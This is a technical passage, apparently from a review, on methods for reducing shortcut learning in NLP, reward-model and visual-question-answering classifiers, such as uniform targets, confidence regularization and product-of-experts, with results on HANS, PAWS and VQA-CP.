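Used alone, the one-versus-rest classifier lowered accuracy in five of the six transfers, so it doesn't explain the improvement. But the size of the uniform target's benefit depends on which classifier is the baseline. With attention keywords, the uniform target gained an average of 3.4 points over the one-versus-rest baseline, or 1.8 points without the transfer from Fine Food to SST-2. It was more accurate than the ordinary softmax classifier in three transfers and less accurate in three.

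The random keywords are a bigger problem for the idea of targeting the shortcut. With them, the network learns to be unsure about random words from the review, whether or not it relied on them. Yet random keywords beat attention keywords in three of the six transfers, by 2.3, 2.5 and 3.7 points, and lost the other three by 1.3 points or less. They also beat the one-versus-rest baseline in all six.

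This doesn't prove that targeting is useless. Words picked at random from a food review will sometimes include "delicious", so they can contain the same cues as the attention keywords. Attention may also have picked the wrong words, because it finds the words that influence the prediction, including those that express the reviewer's verdict. As Eisenstein's pizza example showed, a developer would want to apply the uniform target to "pizza" but not to "delicious".

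In the transfer from Fine Food to SST-2, models trained with either of MASKER's losses alone, using any of the three kinds of keyword, scored between 74.7% and 79.5%, compared with 64.6% for the baseline. A model trained to reconstruct random words, which involves neither a shortcut nor a uniform target, scored 78.8%. Such different changes all helped by at least ten points, so they may share a cause, possibly a difference in training. According to the published settings, BERT trained for six to eight passes through the data with MASKER but only three or four without it, and MASKER also halved the learning rate of the embedding layers. All the models trained until they stopped improving, but an ordinary classifier with MASKER's settings would have been a better baseline.

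The weight on the uniform target is also small. For a completely confident two-class softmax prediction, the uniform-target loss has a gradient of 0.5 on the top logit, which a weight of 0.0001 reduces to 0.00005. The ordinary loss has a gradient that small only when the network gives the right class a probability of 99.995%. The extra term can therefore influence a network that has almost finished fitting its training data, but it can't stop the network from using a cue that is still needed to fit that data.

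The full method also helped with natural language inference, although these results come from single runs. The accuracy of BERT models trained on transcripts of telephone calls rose from 77.4% to 80.4% on letters and from 77.5% to 78.5% on face-to-face conversations. On a third task, scoring how similar two sentences are, the uniform target doesn't apply because there are no classes. Moon and colleagues used only the reconstruction loss there, and BERT still improved under shift, so part of MASKER's benefit doesn't depend on training the model to be unsure. For example, when BERT was trained on descriptions of videos and tested on news headlines, the correlation between its scores and human ones rose from 61.7% to 66.7%.

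### Nine ways to ruin a sentence

Gupta and colleagues didn't start from a suspected shortcut. They defined nine transformations that were meant to leave a sentence without any correct label:

- Four rearrange words: sorting them alphabetically, reversing them, shuffling them, or replacing the second sentence of a pair with a sorted copy of the first.
- Four use the importance of each word: dropping the less important half, replacing that half with random words or with repeats of an important word, or replacing a whole sentence with the most important word from the other one.
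- The ninth uses an old-fashioned translation system, trained only on sentence pairs with one particular label, to write a garbled second sentence.

The ninth comes closest to a deliberate shortcut input, because it keeps phrases that are typical of a label but destroys the meaning.

RoBERTa's average confidence was 98.3% on intact MNLI examples and 94.6% on ruined ones. It kept its original label for 79% of the alphabetically sorted sentences and 57% of the garbled translations. Guessing among the three labels would give 33%. Crowd workers who tried to reconstruct the ruined MNLI examples labelled only 35% of them correctly, compared with 77% of intact ones.

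Ordinary calibration methods didn't fix this. Besides label smoothing, Gupta and colleagues tried focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already gets right, and temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by the same number after training. Focal loss cut the calibration error on intact examples from 0.11 to 0.05, and temperature scaling cut it to 0.09. Yet the share of rearranged sentences that kept their original label fell only from 82.4% to 80.4% and 81.5%. (Temperature scaling can't change which label has the largest logit, so even its small difference must have another cause, perhaps a new random shuffle.)

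They then compared three ways of catching ruined inputs. The first rejects any input on which an ordinary model's confidence is below a threshold. The second adds an entropy term for ruined inputs during training and then applies a threshold. The third trains the model to put ruined inputs in an extra class called "invalid". In each cell below, the first number is accuracy on intact inputs and the second is the share of ruined inputs caught.

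| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Threshold only | Entropy term and threshold | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 87.3% | 83.4% / 58.0% | 86.1% / 89.2% | 85.4% / 97.1% |
| SNLI (inference) | 90.9% | 88.0% / 54.7% | 89.7% / 93.5% | 90.9% / 98.4% |
| QQP (same question?) | 90.7% | 90.3% / 29.2% | 90.3% / 88.7% | 90.1% / 95.2% |
| MRPC (same meaning?) | 89.5% | 89.5% / 36.8% | 88.2% / 99.4% | 88.7% / 99.8% |
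| SST-2 (sentiment) | 94.0% | 90.4% / 35.8% | 92.7% / 95.4% | 92.8% / 96.4% |

The extra class detected the most ruined inputs on every dataset. The extra class and the entropy term each lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point on average. Some of that loss may come from the model wrongly rejecting intact sentences, rather than from it classifying the sentences it accepts less accurately.

An extra "invalid" class is better than an entropy term for catching ruined inputs, but it gives even less reason to expect better accuracy under shift. A network can learn the extra class by raising only the "invalid" logit whenever a sentence looks ruined, leaving the gap between "entailment" and "contradiction" unchanged. An entropy term at least pushes that gap towards zero on ruined sentences, although the network can still do this by detecting the damage, without changing how it treats intact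 sentences.

The models sometimes seemed to learn to recognise a particular kind of damage rather than check whether a sentence makes sense. A model trained with the extra class on sorted sentences caught over 99% of reversed and shuffled sentences, but only 29% of sentences with words dropped. A model trained on sorted copies of the first sentence caught 1% of the sentences with random replacements and almost none of the garbled translations.

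Gupta and colleagues measured accuracy only on the original validation sets, so their results don't show whether their methods help under shift. Reading-comprehension researchers have used similar methods. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) describes a 2021 method that discourages high confidence on HotpotQA questions when the text doesn't contain enough evidence to answer them. The survey also covers training with an extra "unanswerable" label, which is the same idea as the "invalid" class.

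### Scrambled sentences under shift

Entropy training barely changed accuracy on intact MNLI examples in *UnNatural Language Inference*, but the study also tested the model on shifted data.

The model had not trained on SNLI, whose first sentences are photo captions, so SNLI is a mild test of accuracy under shift. Accuracy rose from 88.2% to 88.8% on the SNLI test set and from 87.9% to 88.7% on its development set. These gains are small, but slightly larger than those on MNLI itself.

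The three harder sets come from ANLI, which consists of examples that people wrote to fool models of this kind. On two of them, accuracy started at about 27%, below the 33% expected from guessing, and then fell further. If the model had merely stopped using misleading cues, its accuracy should have risen towards 33%. Each set has only about a thousand examples, so these falls and the small gain on the third set could be due to chance.

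As with the shuffled photographs, scrambling the words may leave core evidence in place. In the study, two experts labelled 200 scrambled pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. One expert got 58% right and the other 38%. The first score is well above guessing, so a careful reader can sometimes recover the meaning from the words without their order.

The formulas in both scrambling papers have the wrong sign. Gupta and colleagues print

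$$L=L_{D}+\lambda H_{D'}$$

where $L_D$ is the ordinary loss and $H_{D'}$ is the entropy on ruined inputs. Minimising this would lower the entropy and make the model more confident about nonsense, so the second term needs a minus sign. The objective in *UnNatural Language Inference* minimises the log-probability of the correct label plus the entropy, which reverses both terms. Since both studies found that models became less confident on damaged inputs, the code presumably had the right signs. Feng and colleagues maximise their objective, so their plus sign is correct.

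### Answers to the wrong question

More recent work has applied the same target to language models. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) updates a model so that its predictions on meaningless inputs are uniform on average, which is meant to remove a built-in preference for certain labels. This is a weaker requirement than a uniform target on each input, because a model could meet it by confidently predicting "positive" on half of the meaningless inputs and "negative" on the rest.

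The closest match to uniform-target training is in reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. Given a question and two answers from other language models, a reward model estimates the probability that the first answer is better. Length is an obvious shortcut. In the training data used in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the preferred answer was longer about 60% of the time.

To make a shortcut input, the developer puts two answers under a question that neither of them addresses. Their length and formatting stay the same, but neither is relevant any more. The label is a tie, or a probability of 0.5 for each answer. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns that difference into a probability, the loss is

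$$-\frac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This is the uniform-target loss for two classes, and it is lowest when $\Delta=0$. A tie is also correct here, unlike the even split for a patch of grass, because two irrelevant answers are about equally useless. The reward model can still keep this loss low while relying on length, by favoring the longer answer only when both answers fit the question.

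Liu and colleagues added these ties along with pairs in which an answer to the question is preferred to an answer to a different question. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2% overall. It rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning.

They then trained chatbots with the different reward models. The win rate below comes from comparisons with GPT-4 and is adjusted for answer length. MT-Bench scores conversations out of ten.

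| Reward model | Win rate | MT-Bench | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 7.27 | 2,416 characters |
| With relevant–irrelevant pairs | 51.7% | 8.44 | 1,722 characters |
| With those pairs and ties | 52.5% | 8.31 | 1,723 characters |

Almost all of the improvement came from the pairs in which the relevant answer wins. The ties added 0.8 points to the win rate, lowered the MT-Bench score slightly and left the answer length unchanged. The relevant–irrelevant pairs work without training the model to be unsure. In these pairs, a short relevant answer beats a long irrelevant one, so length predicts the label less well, and the model can still learn from the core evidence.

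The ties had a larger effect in *Crome*, a method from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025). They had a language model rewrite answers to be better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and trained the reward model to prefer the better version. They also put pairs of answers under irrelevant questions, labelled them as ties, and gave the tie loss the same weight as the ordinary loss. (Their printed objective has an extra minus sign in front of the tie loss, which would reward large differences.) With Gemma-2-9B, a small open language model, accuracy on RewardBench was 81.2% after ordinary training, 82.5% with the method from *RRM*, and 87.8% with *Crome*.

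A second test, reWordBench, comes closer to measuring accuracy under shift. It alters the inputs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. *Crome* was the most accurate model on 21 of the 23 alterations, although it never trained on them.

In the ablation, every version with ties beat the version that used only rewritten answers. Ties helped here but not in the chatbots from *RRM*, perhaps because the rewritten answers here did less to break the link between length and quality. Under shift, another source of ties worked better than irrelevant questions. Srivastava and colleagues got their best result on reWordBench by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse one's style, then labelling the two as a tie under the original question. The model then has all the core evidence and learns that a difference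 in style shouldn't matter.

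## What happens when each training example is doubted in proportion to its bias?

Shortcut inputs are hard to make from text because deleting or scrambling words can leave core evidence behind. A graded method avoids this by keeping every sentence intact and changing its label instead. If a biased model that uses only the suspected shortcut gets a training example right, the developer gives the main model a less confident label for that example. On the most widely used test, this raised accuracy under shift by eight points without lowering in-distribution accuracy. But some of that gain appears even when the less confident labels are unrelated to the shortcut.

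### Confidence regularization

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) called their version confidence regularization. It uses three models. The teacher is BERT, trained on the task in the ordinary way. For natural language inference, the biased model is a small classifier whose only input is how much the two sentences' words overlap. Overlap is a shortcut because sentence pairs in MNLI that share most of their words are usually labelled "entailment". The student is a second copy of BERT and the only model used after training.

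The bias weight $\beta$ of a training example is the probability that the biased model gives to its true label. If the teacher gives class $k$ a probability of $t_k$, the student's target is

$$s_k=\frac{t_k^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}t_j^{\,1-\beta}}$$

Suppose the teacher's probabilities are (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and the bias weight $\beta$ is 0.8. Raising them to the power 0.2 gives 0.979, 0.603 and 0.457, and dividing by their sum gives (0.48, 0.30, 0.22). The table shows the results for the same teacher probabilities at other bias weights.

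| Bias weight $\beta$ | Target |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) |
| 0.5 | (0.69, 0.21, 0.10) |
| 0.8 | (0.48, 0.30, 0.22) |
| 0.95 | (0.37, 0.33, 0.30) |
| 1 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |

The rule amounts to multiplying the teacher's logits by $1-\beta$, so it is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each example. Label smoothing, by contrast, softens every label equally. The rule has no setting to tune, which is useful when there is no shifted data to tune on.

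### How a softer label can change an answer

Since temperature scaling leaves the top class unchanged, it is not obvious why the student should ever give a different answer from the teacher.

In the toy problem with cows and camels, 18 of every 26 photographs with grass and a camel-like outline show cows, and 8 show camels. If the teacher is the best classifier for these two cues, it gives "cow" a probability of 0.69 on all 26. The bias weight is 0.9 for the cow photographs and 0.1 for the camel photographs, so the student's target probability for "cow" is 0.52 on the cows and 0.67 on the camels. These targets average 0.57, so the student still answers "cow".

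Now suppose the teacher has memorised its training photographs and gives the true class a probability of 0.99 every time. The target for "cow" becomes 0.61 on the 18 cows and 0.02 on the 8 camels. The average is 0.43, so a student that learns only from the two cues now predicts "camel". It follows the outline whenever the cues conflict, so the shift no longer lowers its accuracy.

The method therefore relies on a teacher that labels exceptions to the shortcut correctly. A large network can often do this because it labels the same examples it trained on.

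### Product-of-experts and learned-mixin

The main alternative is product-of-experts, which two groups applied to this problem in 2019: Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. It doesn't soften any labels. During training, it multiplies the main model's probabilities $p$ by the biased model's probabilities $b$ and applies the ordinary loss to the result:

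$$\hat{p}=\mathrm{softmax}(\log p+\log b)$$

The biased model stays fixed during training, and the developer discards it afterward. In the toy problem, it already supplies the background's log-odds, $2.20\,s$, so the main model only has to add $1.39\,c$ for the outline, and its weight on the background is exactly zero. Clark and colleagues derive the same result in general, assuming that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label.

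The two methods also weight the exceptions differently. Suppose the main model starts with an even split over three classes, and the biased model gives the true class 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. The gradient on the true logit is then 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, compared with −0.67 in ordinary training. If the biased model gives the true class only 0.1, the gradient is −0.9, so training pushes harder on the exception than it normally would. Confidence regularization never does this, because it lowers the target on biased examples and leaves the exceptions close to the teacher's output.

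He et al. point out that when the biased model predicts an example perfectly, the gradient is zero, so the main model learns nothing from that example, including its core evidence. This can lower accuracy substantially if the biased model is too good. One of their biased models used all the words in both sentences but not their order, and it classified 81.2% of SNLI correctly. Training against it lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 90.8% to 84.7%, and an older network's from 88.0% to 62.3%.

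The independence assumption can also fail. Clark and colleagues tested this by adding a token to the start of the second sentence that usually indicated the label, and another at the end that showed when the first was random. When the first token was random, a model trained with product-of-experts gave the class that token indicated a probability of only 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would average 33%. The model had learned to cancel out the biased model's mistakes, and it kept doing so after training, when the biased model was no longer used.

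Learned-mixin, from the same paper, lets the main model decide how much to trust the biased one:

$$\hat{p}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p+g(x)\log b\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is a positive number that the main model computes from the input. In the two-token test, this raised accuracy on sentences with a random first token from 71.9% to 75.8%. Accuracy after ordinary training was 63.2%.

But the main model can also push $g(x)$ towards zero, which switches the biased model off and leaves ordinary training. Clark and colleagues found that this does sometimes happen, so they added an entropy penalty:

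$$R=w\,H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big)$$

Unlike the confidence penalty, this term discourages high entropy, which keeps the biased model's contribution confident so that it still affects the main model's training. One test used questions about paragraphs that contained a misleading extra sentence. Adding the term raised the average of $g(x)$ from 0.13 to 5.16 and the score from 42.3 to 51.8. On ordinary paragraphs, the score fell from 80.4 to 75.9. The weight $w$ was chosen using the test set, so the gain is probably overstated.

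### Results on HANS

HANS, which McCoy and colleagues published in 2019, contains sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The first sentence entails the second in only half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor". A model that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 50%.

Utama and colleagues compared the three methods on HANS, using overlap as the suspected shortcut. They also trained separate models using a biased model given only the second sentence, and tested them on MNLI-hard, the MNLI examples that such a biased model gets wrong. The last two columns give the results for these separate models.

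| Training | HANS | MNLI | MNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.1% | 84.3% | 76.8% |
| Learned-mixin, with entropy penalty | 64.9% | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Product-of-experts | 69.2% | 83.5% | 79.8% |
| Confidence regularization | 69.1% | 84.6% | 78.3% |

Confidence regularization matched product-of-experts on HANS and did better on ordinary data. With confidence regularization, models trained not to rely on word overlap scored 84.3% on MNLI, the same as with ordinary training, while product-of-experts lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. Product-of-experts gained more on MNLI-hard, 3.0 points compared with 1.5 for confidence regularization.

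The gain on HANS came almost entirely from two of its three parts. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% on pairs in which the second sentence is a continuous stretch of the first, and from 57.9% to 67.2% on pairs in which it is a complete clause of the first. On pairs that only rearrange the words, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 73.3%.

Giving biased examples less weight did about as well as softening their labels. Clark and colleagues multiplied each example's loss by one minus the biased model's probability for the true label. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 69.2%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.2% to 83.5%. Softening the labels instead kept in-distribution accuracy less than a point higher.

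In a third test, FEVER-Symmetric, the classifier judges whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The examples are balanced so that the claim's wording doesn't predict the answer. Confidence regularization raised accuracy from 57.9% to 60.5% on the first version of the test and from 64.4% to 66.2% on the second. In-distribution accuracy also rose slightly, from 85.8% to 86.4%.

Calibration improved too. The expected calibration error on MNLI fell from 9.0% to 5.4%, with no change in accuracy.

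### Does it matter which examples get softer labels?

Confidence regularization changes two things at once. It trains the student on a teacher's probabilities, and it softens those probabilities according to bias. Utama and colleagues separated the two:

| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 61.1% |
| Teacher's probabilities, unscaled | 84.6% | 64.4% |
| True labels, examples reweighted | 84.7% | 65.3% |
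| Full method | 84.3% | 69.1% |

Copying the teacher's unscaled probabilities, known as self-distillation, accounts for 3.3 of the 8.0 points, although it uses no information about the shortcut. The bias weight adds the remaining 4.7 points, well above the full method's standard deviation of 1.2 points across runs.

The reweighting row doesn't show that reweighting is weak, because its weights differed too little between examples to be a fair test. They came from the scaled teacher probability of the true label, which is 0.48 in the worked example with $\beta=0.8$ and 0.87 with $\beta=0.1$. Clark and colleagues' formula would give the same two examples weights of 0.2 and 0.9.

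Self-distillation softens labels only as much as the teacher is unsure. A stricter control would soften them by the same amounts as the full method but assign those amounts to examples at random. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) ran this control on a related method in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*.

The method uses the same scaling rule but replaces the biased model with a score for each example, called its shortcut degree. Half of the score depends on whether the words that most influenced the teacher are among the 5% most strongly associated with a label in the training set. The other half measures how closely the influential words after the first pass through the data match those at the end of training, because models tend to learn shortcuts first. The loss also gives the true label a weight of 0.2, so even when the shortcut degree is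 1, the combined target for the true class is 0.2 + 0.8/3 = 0.47 rather than 0.33.

| Training | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 75.4% | 52.2% |
| Shuffled shortcut degrees | 84.2% | 73.7% | 55.3% |
| Measured shortcut degrees | 84.4% | 77.1% | 58.0% |

HANS accuracy starts lower here because the classification layer on top of BERT is different. Shuffling the degrees of doubt among the training examples preserved more than half of the gain on HANS, but turned a 1.7-point gain on MNLI-hard into a 1.7-point loss. Targeting the right examples therefore matters on MNLI-hard, while much of the improvement on HANS seems to come from softer labels in general.

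Du and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding a rare punctuation mark to 10% of the "entailment" examples. When they put the mark on every test example, an ordinary model answered "entailment" every time. A model trained with their method got 30% of the contradictions and 18% of the neutral pairs right, so the shortcut still determined most of its answers.

### Paraphrases

Confidence regularization did much worse on PAWS, which tests whether a model can tell if two questions mean the same thing. The two questions in each pair share most of their words, but most pairs are not duplicates. For example, one question might be about converting euros to dollars and the other about converting dollars to euros. The training data, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), contains few pairs like this. The last column below averages the two PAWS columns, so a model that always gave the same answer would score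 50%.

| Training | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates | PAWS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% | 53.4% |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5% | 91.9% | 69.7% | 51.7% | 60.7% |
| Product-of-experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% | 60.5% |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% | 55.4% |

Confidence regularization doubled accuracy on non-duplicates, but only to 19.8%, and lowered accuracy on duplicates by 5.9 points. Product-of-experts reached 49.9% on non-duplicates but lost 25.9 points on duplicates. Much of its apparent advantage comes from answering "not a duplicate" more often, regardless of the question. Average accuracy across the two classes rose by about 7 points with product-of-experts and 2 points with confidence regularization.

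Utama and colleagues blame the training data. The overlap model gave the true label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the QQP examples, but only 12% of the MNLI examples. They conclude that most of the QQP targets were close to uniform and gave the student too little to learn from. How close a target is to uniform also depends on the teacher's confidence. If the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.99, the target for that class is 0.71 when the bias weight is 0.8 and 0.56 when it is 0.95.

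The toy problem suggests another reason, that confidence regularization corrects strong shortcuts only partially. If the outline were right just 60% of the time, the photographs with grass and a camel-like outline would include six cows for every camel. Even with a teacher that had memorised every label, the average target for "cow" would be 0.53, so the student would go back to following the grass. Product-of-experts would still follow the outline, because it removes the background's full log-odds. Word order may be a similarly weak cue in QQP, where overlap alone correctly classifies almost 80% of the examples.

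Accuracy improved when the training data included more exceptions to the shortcut. After Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS examples to the training data, overall accuracy on the remaining PAWS examples was 71.6% with ordinary training and 77.1% with confidence regularization. Product-of-experts got 93% of the non-duplicates right but greatly reduced accuracy on duplicates.

### Without naming the shortcut

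HANS and PAWS both test the shortcut that the biased model was built to capture. In a follow-up, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020), Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych tried to find biased examples without choosing a shortcut first. They trained a copy of BERT for three epochs on just 2,000 MNLI examples, which was enough for it to learn easy surface patterns, and used its probabilities as the bias weights.

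Confidence regularization with these weights raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 67.7%, slightly less than with the overlap model, and lowered accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 83.9%. It still did poorly on PAWS. Its F1 score for non-duplicates, which combines how many the model finds with how often it is right about them, rose from 17.6 to 33.1, while product-of-experts with the same kind of weights scored 69.4.

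The MNLI models were also tested on four other inference datasets. These datasets were not designed around overlap, so they are closer to an ordinary distribution shift.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Change, overlap model | Change, model trained on few examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2% | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| RTE | 63.6% | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 58.6% | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| SciTail | 65.4% | +1.4 | +0.4 |

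With the overlap model, the gain was eight points on HANS but averaged only 0.4 points on other data. With the model trained on few examples, the average gain on other data was 1.1 points.

*Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) introduces SoftLE, which softens a label whenever the teacher's confidence is above 0.9, without using a biased model. SoftLE moves the probability taken from the label to an extra dummy class instead of spreading it over the real classes, and ignores the dummy class at test time.

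This differs from the uniform target more than it seems to, because the target for the wrong real classes stays at zero, so the loss never favours an even split between "entailment" and "contradiction". It is also barely selective, because near the end of training on FEVER, the teacher was more than 90% confident on over nine-tenths of the ordinary examples.

SoftLE raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.1% but lowered it on MNLI from 84.5% to 81.2%. He, Deng and colleagues list higher scores for confidence regularization on both. SoftLE did better on FEVER, where in-distribution accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.5% and accuracy on the first FEVER-Symmetric test rose from 55.1% to 60.3%. Accuracy on that test reached only 57.7% when they softened the labels from the start instead of after two ordinary passes through the data. The benefit of waiting is surprising if models pick up shortcuts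 early, because the labels are still hard during that period.

Du, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Stable Natural Language Understanding via Information Entropy Guided Debiasing* that earlier automatic detection methods miss some biases and mistake part of a sentence's meaning for bias.

### Asking for the same answer instead

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, dropped the softer labels. They mask the words that they suspect of being shortcuts and train the model to give the same prediction with and without them. The extra loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the prediction $p$ on the original sentence and the prediction $q$ on the masked one:

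$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

The developer would paint over the grass, rather than the cow as in a shortcut input, and penalise any change in the classifier's prediction.

The loss also prevents a failure that uniform-target training allows, in which the network detects the mask and keeps using the shortcut on intact inputs. If masking removes every trace of the shortcut, the prediction on the masked input can't depend on it. The masked and intact predictions can then match on every input only if the network ignores the shortcut on intact inputs too. But the loss depends on masking the right words. Masking "not" would teach the network to treat "the film is good" and "the film is not good" alike.

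In the experiments, accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.6%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.5%. Accuracy on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 41.8%, while accuracy on QQP fell from 91.0% to 90.7%. Confidence regularization had achieved about the same result on HANS five years earlier, and the PAWS result is still worse than always answering "not a duplicate". The experiments also used the same model, BERT-base from 2018, so they don't show whether current language models would benefit.

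### Is the shortcut still in the network?

A model can stop relying on a shortcut while its internal features still encode it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this by freezing trained models and fitting a linear classifier, called a probe, to their internal features. The probe predicted whether every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. They scored it by compression, the number of bits needed to record the answers without the probe divided by the number needed with it. A score of 1 means the features don't help, and higher scores mean overlap is easier to extract from them.

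On MNLI, compression was 1.9 for BERT before it was trained on the task, 3.2 after ordinary training and 4.6 after confidence regularization. Accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs with rearranged words rose from 38.9% to 53.2%. The model made fewer mistakes caused by word overlap, but overlap was easier to detect from its features. Every other method tested on MNLI, including product-of-experts, also raised compression. One of these methods gives less weight to examples that the biased model gets right, and strengthening it raised compression further.

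The softened labels may explain this for confidence regularization. They are less confident on entailed pairs with high overlap, so a student network that detects overlap can fit them better. Training therefore rewards the network for continuing to detect the shortcut, just as a uniform target rewards it for detecting damage.

The pattern doesn't always hold. On SNLI, confidence regularization lowered compression from 4.6 to 4.2 but still raised accuracy on the same HANS pairs from 48.4% to 62.0%. On FEVER, where the probe looked for negative words, compression barely changed (2.97 and 3.03), and neither did accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric (56.0% and 56.2%). Across seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the correlation between compression and improvement under shift ranged from −0.26 to 0.76, but each correlation was based on only six to eight models.

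Mendelson and Belinkov note that making a shortcut easier to extract isn't necessarily harmful. A model may need to detect that two sentences share all their words in order to check the word order more carefully. But further training on data with the same shortcut could bring the old behaviour back, because the last layer would only have to start using a feature the model already represents.

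## Were the gains in visual question answering real?

Later tests suggest that most of the gains in visual question answering, the task of answering a question about a picture, were not real. A close relative of uniform-target training raised accuracy under shift on this task by 16 points, twice the gain from softer labels on HANS. But most of those points came from yes–no questions, on a test whose answer frequencies roughly reverse those of the training data. On tests built in other ways, the same training loss raised or lowered accuracy by about one point or less.

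### Answering without looking

Visual question answering networks usually choose from a fixed list of a thousand or more common answers, so they are classifiers. The question alone often suggests the answer. In VQA v2, a standard collection of photographs and human-written questions about them, "tennis" is a good guess whenever a question starts with "What sport". In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) found that a network that saw only the question got 43.0% of the VQA v2 answers right, compared with 59.7% for the best network that also saw the photograph. The makers of VQA v2 had already tried to make guessing from the question less successful by pairing each question with two similar photographs that have different answers.

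Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the collection into a harder test called VQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors". They grouped the questions by type (the first few words, such as "what color is the") and answer, then put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. For example, if "white" answers a "what color is the" question in the training set, it doesn't answer any question of that type in the test set.

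Always giving the most common training answer for each question type scores 32.1% on VQA v2 but 8.8% on VQA-CP. The VQA-CP score is above zero only because the people who supplied the reference answers sometimes disagreed. On VQA-CP, the question-only network fell to 16.0% and the best network to 36.3%. The question type is the shortcut, but a network can't ignore the question, because the words determine what it must look for in the image.

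### Training against the original answer

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering*, made shortcut inputs by keeping the question and swapping in a random photograph from the same training batch. They used UpDn, a 2018 network that represents a photograph as a set of detected objects. They trained it in the ordinary way for 12 passes through the data, then for 20 more with an extra loss. If $A_i$ is the answer to question $Q_i$ about its own photograph, and $I'_i$ is the random replacement, the full objective is

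$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(A_i\mid Q_i,I'_i)$$

The extra loss is the average probability of the original answer when the photograph is wrong. It is lowest when that answer has zero probability, however the network divides the probability among the other answers. Suppose the choices are white, black and red, and the original answer is white. A prediction of 100% black has a loss of 0, while an even split across the three has a loss of 0.33. The network can therefore lower this loss by switching from a confident "white" to an equally confident "black", without becoming less certain.

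The gradients differ too. If the original answer has probability $P$, the gradient on its logit is $P(1-P)$, and the gradient on the logit of any other answer $k$ is $-P\,p_k$, so training raises the logit of the most likely alternative the most. Like the entropy term, this loss has little effect on very confident predictions. At $P=0.98$ with three answers, its gradient on the top logit is 0.02, compared with 0.65 for the uniform-target loss.

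Over a whole training set, the difference matters more. Suppose 80% of the questions of one type have the answer "no", and a random photograph tells the network nothing. The network then gives "no" the same probability $p$ every time, and the extra loss averages

$$0.8\,p+0.2\,(1-p)=0.2+0.6\,p$$

This loss is lowest at $p=0$, where the model answers "yes" with certainty. The uniform target would give $p=0.5$ regardless of the training frequencies. Zhu and colleagues first wrote the loss as $-\log(1-P)$, which is lowest at $p=0.2$, the reverse of the training frequencies. They switched to the plain probability because its gradient was more stable.

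The ordinary loss on correctly matched photographs pulls the network back towards "no". If the network ignored photographs altogether, the pull towards "yes" would be stronger once $\alpha$ exceeded 2. Zhu and colleagues got their best result with $\alpha=3$ and an ordinary loss that scores each answer separately. With cross-entropy they used $\alpha=1.2$, at which a network that ignored photographs would still favour "no", but with a probability of 0.63 instead of 0.80.

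The same pull doesn't help on questions with hundreds of possible answers. It favours answers that never fit the question, such as "Tuesday" for a question about colour, and these are wrong in the test set too.

A random photograph isn't always a clean shortcut input either. A question about the colour of a banana has no answer if the photograph has no banana, but "Is there a dog in the picture?" still has a correct answer, usually "no". If the original answer was also "no", the loss trains the network away from a correct answer.

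The table shows the best result on VQA-CP, averaged over ten runs. The shares of each kind of question follow from the reported accuracies.

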